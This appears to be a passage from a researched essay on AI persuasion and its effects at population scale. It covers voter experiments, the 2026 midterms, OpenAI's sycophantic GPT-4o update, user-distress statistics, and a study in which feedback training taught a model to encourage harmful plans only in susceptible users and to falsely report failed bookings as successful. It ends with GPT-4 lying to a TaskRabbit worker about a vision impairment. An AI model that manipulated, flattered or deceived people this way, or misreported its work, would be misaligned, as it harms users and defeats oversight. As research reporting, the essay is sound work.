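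The figure of 0.034 presumably averages over everyone who had the biased chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. In that case,

average effect = share of users with whom the topic came up × average effect on those users.

The same small average effect can arise in very different ways. If the policy came up with only one user in ten, the chatbot may have changed those users' views as much as an overt conversation would have. If it came up with everyone, the chatbot had little effect despite many opportunities. Choosing a subject that people raise more often could increase an operator's influence in the first case, but wouldn't help much in the second.

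A stealth argument is probably weaker than an overt one, even when the AI has an opportunity to make it. In an overt conversation, the person spends several minutes on one subject and the AI can answer every objection. A remark in the middle of a café budget has room for only one or two facts, and the number of facts was the best predictor of persuasion in the laboratory. The user may also skip the remark because they want the budget.

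Timing probably widened the gap as well. The overt conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. A stealth argument made in the second week would have lost much of its effect by the eighth.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a conversation that openly tries to persuade them. This seems right for most users, but a chatbot could ask, "Would you like to hear the case against that?" If one user in ten accepted, and the conversation worked as well on them as on Kalla's participants, the average shift across everyone asked would be about 2 percentage points, or twice the stealth effect. The experiment can't show how many would accept, because Kalla assigned people to the conversation.

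### Getting people to listen

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. A person has to *receive* a message before they can *accept* it, so

P(persuaded) = P(receives the message) × P(accepts it, having received it).

Most laboratory experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He argues that getting someone's attention, the step these experiments skip, is harder, and that changing a view they have already formed is harder still.

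In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli similarly argues that the people in the studies have volunteered to read long messages full of information and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to quickly get the attention of people who haven't agreed to listen. Tadepalli also suspects that people who are willing to take part in the studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

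The evidence for the attention bottleneck is better than the evidence about settled views. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, an AI won over nearly half of listeners who had opposed a policy. But many people who know which party they vote for have never thought much about a particular policy. The shift was much smaller when an AI argued with American voters about a presidential candidate.

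People may also refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot, or think less of the campaign for using one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments force exposure and don't examine whether people regard this kind of outreach as legitimate. In the laboratory, nobody argues back after the conversation ends, but a voter who hears from one party's chatbot may soon hear from the other's. If both are equally persuasive, much of their effect will cancel out.

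In 2018, Kalla and his fellow political scientist David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in the United States, including door-to-door canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Contact months before an election sometimes changed voters' preferences when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the change had usually faded by election day. A more persuasive canvasser could presumably have some effect, but it would still need to last until people voted.

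### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of finding an audience.

In two survey experiments on 10,417 people, chatbots using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. One experiment followed people for five weeks, after which about 57% of the chatbot's effect and 56% of the video's remained. The researchers then ran a simulation that added the cost of getting each message in front of voters.

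Despite the lower price, the researchers judged that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat. A campaign can reach another million people by buying more television time, but it has no comparable way to get a million people to talk with a chatbot. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

Chatbots have since become more persuasive than advertisements. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots shifted views about tuition by 20 points, compared with 14 for a short video of a human advocate. They shifted views on the minimum wage by about 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for a campaign advertisement that the researchers had tested earlier. If conversations become 50% more persuasive and nothing else in the simulation changes, the cost per persuaded voter falls by a third, to between $32 and $49, but willing listeners are no easier to find.

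These prices are also for changing someone's mind about a policy. A voter who comes to support cheaper tuition for immigrants may still vote for a candidate who opposes it, so changing a vote would cost more.

### From three million texts to a few hundred votes

Some American campaigns tried AI canvassing by text message before the midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how the services work. A campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and other approved material, and an AI agent texts voters and answers their replies. One vendor's software scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the candidate) and sends the score to the campaign.

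Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of only about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had a similar rate, with about 400 people replying to 23,000 texts. Santalucia took his firm's results as a sign that people engage, and some clearly do. One woman texted with an agent for more than half an hour and told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone.

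The experiment on the 2024 presidential election gives a rough idea of how many votes Vector's conversations could have changed. About one in 25 American participants switched their voting intention, and about a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month, according to figures from David Rand reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

| Step | Rate | Number |
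|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | 1.2% of texts | 35,000 |
| Voters who change their intention | 1 in 25 | 1,400 |
| Voters whose change lasts a month | 1 in 3 | about 470 |

The chain depends on several assumptions, most of which flatter the firm:

- Each conversation was with a different voter, and these voters were as open to switching as the people in the experiment. If half of them already supported Vector's client, there were far fewer to win over.
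- Every conversation was as persuasive as one in the experiment, where the median length was about six minutes. Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, but others probably stop after a message or two. Some campaigns also use the agents mainly to find out what voters care about.
- A changed intention becomes a changed vote. Rand himself cautions that they aren't the same.
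- The opposing campaign won nobody back.

The last row also assumes that every conversation took place a month before the election, and that changed intentions fade at the same rate as the average shift in opinion. Conversations in the final week would have lost less of their effect by election day.

So 1,400 is about the most we could expect at the American switching rate. That rate could be too low, because most voters know much less about a candidate for the House of Representatives than they knew about Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland, roughly one participant in ten switched. At that rate, the conversations would have changed 3,500 intentions, and nearly 1,200 of those changes would have lasted a month.

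A few hundred votes can decide a presidential election, as in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida by 537. But Vector worked for more than one campaign, so any votes it changed were spread over different contests, and most contests are not that close.

### The 2026 midterms

There was no obvious sign of an effect on a larger scale in the midterms. In the final weekend before the vote, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated ads, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the*. Their sponsors had spent more than $187 million promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Most of the sponsors were Republican, but the Democrats won by a landslide.

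One of the ads showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, who was running in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Both men won. Researchers and campaign strategists found many of the ads too absurd to believe, and voters may have seen them as manipulative.

Tadepalli treats the election result as evidence against AI persuasion. He argues that if the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because polls miss for many reasons and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect. Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads, and there is no control group to test this.

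The ads were also a poor test of what the laboratory experiments measured. AI made videos cheaper to produce, but viewers still couldn't ask questions. Text canvassing is much closer to the experiments, but it reached too few people for any effect to be visible in a national result.

Foreign governments had little visible success either. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but their efforts appeared minimal overall. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, examined three groups of China-linked accounts on X and found that most of the attention they received came from their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts, boosted by over 1,000 bots, though it also targeted Israeli and French elections.

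Earlier influence operations also had trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli notes that when OpenAI first reported on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Some of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Investigators can count only the operations they find. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts might come to light much later, and that people targeted by an operation have an incentive to keep quiet. Messages in private apps are especially hard to trace. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University, added that researchers depend on social media companies for the data they need. He is more worried that fakes will gradually erode trust in institutions, which would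 not show up in an election result.

If an election passes with no obvious sign of AI influence, we can rule out a large, one-sided shift in votes that nothing else could explain. But we can't tell whether AI shifted the vote by one point or not at all.

### An assistant already has its users' attention

The bottleneck argument applies most clearly to campaigns, which have to interrupt people. A general assistant doesn't have to, because more than a billion people a week open one themselves, and some ask it about politics. Chen and colleagues worry about people's dependence on assistants because someone who gained control of one could use it for mass persuasion without having to find an audience.

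People do discuss politics with their AI assistants. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a study in which Princeton researchers recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and had them put a set of questions to their own accounts. One question was what ChatGPT could tell about the person from past conversations. ChatGPT reported conversations about politics, elections or government for 41% of participants before the midterms and 50% of a similar group afterwards.

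ChatGPT rarely used this opportunity to steer votes. When participants named the issue they cared about most and asked whom to vote for, it recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. A week after the election, when the researchers asked whom the participants should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Before the election, answers that drew on the user's history also leaned slightly towards the user's own party. That kind of bias would be more likely to reinforce people's views than change them. But the researchers recorded only what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone changed their mind. OpenAI also chose to make ChatGPT this cautious, and could choose otherwise.

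Kalla's experiment is a more direct test, because his chatbot had users for eight weeks and did try to change their views. It converted about one in a hundred. Having someone's attention for a café budget is evidently different from having it for an argument about economic policy, because the topic still has to come up and the person has to be interested in it. The 41% and 50% in the Princeton study don't resolve this problem, because they include any mention of politics or government in a person's remembered history, while a campaign usually cares about one candidate or policy.

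But one in a hundred is a lot by the standards of campaign contact. On the generous assumptions above, Vector's texts changed about one voting intention per 2,100 messages. The stealth chatbot changed about 20 times as many minds per person, although people probably change their minds about a policy more readily than about a candidate. The reply to the bottleneck argument is therefore partly right. An assistant avoids the step where a text campaign loses nearly 99% of its audience, but it loses most of its persuasive power because its users came for something else.

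### Other topics, longer periods and less scrupulous systems

Kalla tested one economic policy, on which his participants already had a view. People are probably easier to influence when they want advice. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most of the questions were about household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending.

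The same conversations did little to change people's uncertainty about inflation or their understanding of economics. An AI can evidently change what people do without changing much of what they believe, and an attitude survey like Kalla's would not detect that change in behavior.

The effect also varies by topic. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, and found that it influenced financial decisions most and health decisions least, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending in Controlled*. The researchers suggested that safety training had made the model cautious and repetitive on health. But participants had to exchange at least five messages with it, so the study didn't measure how often these topics would come up on their own.

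Eight weeks is short compared with the years that some people will spend with an assistant. Whether a longer experiment would find a larger effect depends on how quickly each small shift fades. If two-thirds of any shift disappeared within a month, as in the American voter study, and the rest kept fading at the same rate, the total effect would level off, reaching almost nine-tenths of its final size within eight weeks. If nothing faded, a year would produce 6.5 times the effect of eight weeks, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The long-term effect is probably somewhere in between, because a small part of the change lasted for months in the laboratory follow-ups.

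A less scrupulous system might also do better by steering conversations towards a topic, rather than waiting for it to arise, or by remembering which arguments a user had found convincing. Deception would not necessarily help. The DeepMind researchers found no consistent relationship between how often Gemini tried to manipulate people and how often it succeeded. When they told it to manipulate people, it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, it used them in 8.8%, and some participants' beliefs still shifted measurably.

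In all these experiments, people chose the goal. Kalla's chatbot had to argue about the same policy with everyone, including users who had no interest in it. A long-term planning agent with its own goal could leave those users alone and wait for the few whose questions gave it a chance to advance that goal.

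## How do small effects add up across a very large number of people?

An effect that changes one mind in a hundred would change a million minds in a population of 100 million. Those changes would shift public opinion as a whole if they all went the same way, but would cancel out if half went in each direction. The same average could also come from a much stronger effect on a few people.

### A small shift in the average

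Suppose that people's attitudes to a new road follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that only people whose opposition passes some threshold will join a protest. If the threshold lies *z* standard deviations above the average, and something moves everyone δ standard deviations towards it, then

share beyond the threshold = 1 − Φ(*z* − δ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*.

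If 1% of people are ready to protest at first, *z* is 2.326. We can set δ to 0.034, the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion in Kalla's experiment. The share ready to protest then rises to 1.094%, an increase of about 94,000 people per 100 million.

The same shift moves far more people across a threshold in the middle of the distribution, because more people are close to it. If the population began evenly split on the road, about 1.4 million people per 100 million would change sides. But groups at the extremes grow by a larger percentage. The number of protesters rises by 9%, while the number of opponents rises by less than 3%.

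This example assumes the chatbot pushes everyone towards opposition. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it would have moved people at both extremes towards the middle and reduced the number of protesters. The example also assumes people near the threshold are as easy to move as everyone else. If strong opponents of the road have already heard most of the arguments, the increase in protesters would be smaller.

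A shift of this size can matter to a country and still be too small for most experiments to detect. An experiment would need about 13,600 people in each group, roughly 13 times as many as Kalla had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations.

### Facebook's voting experiments

Facebook had enough users to measure a very small effect on people's behavior. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, it showed about 60 million adults a banner encouraging them to vote. The banner included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,000 people saw the banner without the faces, and 613,000 saw no banner. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, then matched 6.3 million users to public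 records of who had voted.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no banner, with a margin of error of about 0.33 points. The researchers estimated that the banner directly brought about 60,000 extra people to the polls. If the effect was the same on all 60 million people, the number would be about 230,000. The researchers' estimate is lower because it counts only people whose voting records they could match.

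An estimated 280,000 more people voted because their close friends saw the banner. Users had about ten close friends on average, and each friend who saw the banner raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points. This estimate is less certain than the direct one, because chance alone could have produced an apparent effect of up to 0.17 points. Together the two estimates come to 340,000 votes, or 0.14% of the voting-age population.

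Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that turnout was 0.24 percentage points higher among people assigned to see the messages, after adjusting for who had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.17 points and could have been chance. The estimated effect per person was smaller than in the first experiment, but Facebook had grown, so the estimated number of extra voters rose from 60,000 to 90,000. Close friends of the people assigned to see the messages added perhaps another 180,000.

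An assistant might not be able to reproduce this. Persuading someone to vote is different from changing whom they vote for, and in 2010 the banner had no measurable effect without the friends' faces, which are absent from a private conversation with an assistant. However, people repeat what an assistant has told them, and in both elections the estimated effect on friends was larger than the effect on the people who saw the message. Studies that measure only the user could miss a large part of the total effect.

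### Bias that nobody asked for

Facebook tried to get people to vote, and Kalla used a chatbot to persuade people, but a model can also shift average opinion when nobody has asked it to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments.

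Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote either in its default style, as "a historian and teacher", or after the researchers had given it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

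| Summary | Average score | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers about as far as the deliberately conservative ones did, though in the opposite direction. Their effect was four times that of Kalla's stealth chatbot, but the researchers measured it right after people finished reading, before it had time to fade.

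The evidence for the default bias is weaker than these averages suggest. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no clear effect of the default summaries on any of the three groups, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. Wikipedia may also have a bias of its own, so the experiment measures the difference between two sources, neither of which is a neutral standard. But GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to many similar events that the researchers checked, so the bias isn't limited to these two events.

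Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*. That is possible, but the experiment lasted only one sitting, and most effects of this kind fade.

A voice assistant that was given no side to argue has produced a similar result. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people rated an issue on an 11-point scale from "not far enough" to "too far" before and after talking with an AI. Compared with a control group, a non-directive AI moved ratings 0.37 points towards "not far enough". An AI in the "too far" condition moved them 0.38 points the other way, so the supposedly neutral conversation influenced people about as much as the one meant to sway them.

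Accidental bias can also affect what people buy. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries are more positive. If a chatbot's summaries are equally positive about every brand of kettle, people will buy more kettles, but no brand will gain an advantage over the others.

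### Why a large population doesn't average out a shared bias

Random effects on individuals tend to cancel out in a large population. If one reply happens to make Anna keener on a candidate and another happens to put Ben off, the candidate's total support hardly changes. But if the same model answers both of them and is biased, the effects add up because the bias tends to push both in the same direction.

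Suppose that each of *N* people votes for a candidate with probability *p*, and that ρ is the correlation between any two people's votes (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always match). Then

variance of the number of votes = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and dividing it by *N* gives the typical variation in the candidate's share of the vote. The table uses 100 million voters and a *p* of 0.5.

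| Correlation between any two voters (ρ) | Typical variation in the candidate's share (percentage points) | Number of independent voters who would vary as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 100 million |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | about 1 million |
| 0.0004 | 1.0 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.001 is far too small to notice between two people, but it makes the result of the whole election about 300 times more variable. Adding more voters barely reduces this variation, because once *N* is large, the variation in the share is close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)ρ), which doesn't depend on *N*.

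Very small effects can produce these correlations. Suppose a developer is about to release a new model that will slightly favour one of two candidates, and nobody can predict which. If the bias changes one vote in a hundred, the favoured candidate will get 51% of the vote instead of 50%. Before the release, each candidate's share is equally likely to be 49% or 51%, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.0004, the third row of the table.

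No one has measured how much correlation a shared assistant adds, so the table shows only what would follow from a given value. People's votes were correlated long before AI, because voters watch the same news and face the same prices. The formula uses the same correlation for every pair of people, which is a simplification, because two users of the same model will have more in common than users of different models.

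Different models can share a bias too, if they learned from the same text. *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) includes two audits in which commercial models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. The paper links this to state control of the media and warns that governments have a growing incentive to shape what models learn. A bias with this origin could affect everyone who asks in Chinese, whichever company's assistant they use.

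A shared bias may also reach people who never talk to an assistant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* examines models that polish people's posts before publication or add context to posts that people share. If a model makes thousands of posts slightly more favourable to one side, their readers get a slightly different impression of what other people think.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

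On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and by the next day it had reached all users. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers aimed to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

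OpenAI did not intend this. During training, the company scores a model's replies in several ways and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the effect of the score that had limited flattery. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

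OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

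By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A change that the company had expected to be fairly subtle altered the behaviour of one of the world's most popular assistants within two days, and OpenAI had largely reversed it within five. This speed is an advantage of having one shared model, because correcting the same bad habit in a million human advisers would take much longer.

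OpenAI's account shows that many people encountered the same fault at once, but not how much their beliefs or behaviour changed. A sycophantic assistant tells both socialists and conservatives that they're right, which could drive them further apart without changing the average opinion.

Small effects are more likely to push people in the same direction when the question is whether to act. Suppose Anna feels like resigning and Ben feels like suing his neighbour. An assistant that urges impulsive action encourages both of them, so resignations and lawsuits might both rise. Political surveys would be a poor way to detect this effect.

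People noticed the flattery within days because it was obvious. A model that changed one vote in a hundred could reach just as many people, but individual users would have nothing strange to report.

### Rare but strong reactions

Some effects matter because they are severe, even though they are too rare to shift any average. If each of *N* people has a small probability *p* of a severe reaction, then

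expected number of cases = *Np*

and, if the cases are independent,

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose one in a billion users of an AI assistant reacts in a particular way in a given week. If the assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users, we should expect 1.2 cases a week, with about a 70% chance of at least one. At the same rate, a village doctor who sees ninety patients a week would wait more than 200,000 years, on average, for the first case. If the rate were one in a million, the assistant would produce 1,200 cases a week, but its developer would be unlikely to see even one in a trial of 10,000 people.

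Correlation between cases doesn't change the expected number, *Np*, but it does change the chance of at least one. Suppose that half of all possible updates to a model have no such effect and the other half have double the usual risk. The average is still 1.2 cases a week, but the chance of any in the first week falls to about 45%. When cases do occur, there will be about twice as many. Correlation can therefore produce long quiet periods followed by clusters.

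### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The largest published figures on rare responses come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on the about 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week that October.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of users |
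|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

We can't add up the rows because some people show more than one sign. If the rates have stayed the same, 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 1.8 million with indicators of suicidal planning or intent. But OpenAI has since replaced its models, and it described the rates as initial estimates that could change materially.

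The real numbers could also be much lower. OpenAI explains that detecting rare conditions produces many false alarms. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time. In a million people, the test will flag 99 of the 100 who have the condition, but also 9,999 who don't, so about 1% of the people it flags have the condition. OpenAI doesn't publish an error rate for its own detectors. Even clinicians who read the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

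These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any week whether or not they used a chatbot, and some turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis. Unlike a crisis, attachment to ChatGPT can't occur without ChatGPT, but someone might become attached to it because they were already lonely, and it might make the loneliness better or worse.

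To find out what ChatGPT contributes, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of it, or none. A company that runs A/B tests can already make part of this comparison. If it randomly assigned users to the old and new versions, and signs of distress became more common among people with the new one, the new model would be the likely cause. But if the difference appeared only in users' messages, it might just mean that they felt more comfortable confiding in the new model.

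The figures show how many people may depend on ChatGPT responding well at a bad moment. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. These are the company's own estimates, and they measure what the model writes, not how users fared. Still, a small change in the quality of its replies could affect many people. If better replies led even one in a thousand of those 1.2 million users to get help, that would be 1,200 people a week.

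### Distorted beliefs and regretted messages

Conversations can give some evidence of whether people act on an assistant's replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for *situational disempowerment* in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A person is disempowered in this sense if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic.

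A conversation has the *potential* to disempower someone if it could lead to one of these results. The most common serious problem was severe potential to distort a person's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. These rates are per conversation, so we can't compare them directly with OpenAI's rates per user.

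The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me". At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 48,000 distorted beliefs and 18,000 actions against users' own values each day. The researchers think they probably missed cases, since people who regret following advice may not come back to tell the assistant.

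Even these cases don't establish that Claude was the cause. Claude most often distorted reality by confirming what users already suspected, and users then built on the confirmation. A person who already believed that strangers were following them might have gone on believing it without Claude. But if Claude told them they were right, it missed a chance to help and could have made them more certain or more likely to act.

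The risk was concentrated in particular subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. A low average across all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who uses an assistant mainly to discuss their marriage.

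In user ratings from the previous year, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, presumably because they had noticed the problem. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had begun leaving ratings.

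### Training that singles out susceptible users

If some people give harmful replies a thumbs-up, a model that learns from those ratings might learn to treat those people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it to produce replies that the simulated users would rate highly.

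In one set of conversations, the model played a therapist to simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. When every user approved of encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them. The researchers then had only some users approve of encouragement and the rest prefer sound advice. Even when just 2% approved of encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

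The model learned to find vulnerable people without being told to, because its training rewarded approval and it could get the most approval by giving each kind of user what they would reward. This habit from training doesn't require the model to have a goal beyond the conversation. The model's written reasoning sometimes described deceiving a user for the user's own good, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

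An average can easily hide harm concentrated in a small share of users. If an AI moved 2% of its users by 1.7 standard deviations and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.034 standard deviations, the same as Kalla found, though nothing suggests that this happened in his experiment. Standard tests can also miss this harm. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

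Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. In another set of conversations, where the model's ticket-booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead.

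The experiment shows that training can produce targeting, but not how common targeting is in products that people use. Another language model played the users, and the researchers made the susceptible ones easy to identify by describing them as gullible or overdependent, though the trained model could still pick them out when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Some scenarios were deliberately artificial. A developer would also normally combine users' ratings with other scores, as OpenAI did. But the GPT-4o update shows that ratings from real users can weaken a model's other training, and the Claude study shows that real users approve of some replies that mislead them.

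### When effects cancel or do good

Rival assistants with opposite biases would partly cancel each other out. If half of a population used a model that shifted its users 0.034 standard deviations to the left, and the other half used one that shifted them equally far right, the population's average would not change, but the gap between the two halves would grow by 0.068 standard deviations. Competition between models does more to prevent a shift in the average than to prevent disagreement, especially if people choose the assistant that already shares their views.

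Shared influence can also make people better informed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that kept its replies short reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 14 points, and one that wrote twice as much did not do detectably better. An openly persuasive version reduced belief by about 9 points. Only the version that had to argue without evidence did clearly worse. Short replies suit everyday use better than long ones, so a model that reliably corrected false claims could make a great many people better informed, if they raised the subject.

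It also matters whether a person is corrected before acting on a false belief. Costello and colleagues found that an immediate correction can undo a false belief that an AI has induced. If the person has already resigned from a job or spent money because of the belief, correcting it won't reverse the resignation or recover the money.

For a rare effect, we could subtract the number of people harmed from the number helped. If a fraction *b* of *N* users benefit and a fraction *h* suffer harm of the same size, the net number helped is *N*(*b* − *h*). This calculation is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. If an update helped 2,000 people through a crisis and harmed 500 others, a developer who saw only the net figure of 1,500 would have no reason to look for the people who were harmed.

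## What can people be brought to do on an AI system's behalf?

People have run errands, given money, signed petitions and made decisions at work because of what an AI system told them. In nearly all documented cases, a person had set the system's goal, and the results were mostly small or easy to reverse. Some AI safety researchers nevertheless argue that a system with a goal of its own could take control of the world through human helpers.

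### Paid work

The best-known case comes from a safety test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in March 2023, when it released the model. A team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became the independent testing organisation METR, wanted to know whether the model could gather resources and keep copies of itself running. METR's *The TaskRabbit example* gives the full record. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to open an account with a service that solves captchas. (Captchas are the picture puzzles that websites use to keep software out.)

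GPT-4 offered $20, and a worker opened the account within about 15 minutes. Logging in required another captcha. GPT-4 proposed passing it to another copy of itself, so a researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve captchas. The worker solved one and then asked, jokingly, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the next captcha too, but it had expired by the time GPT-4 tried to submit the answer, and the researchers stopped there.

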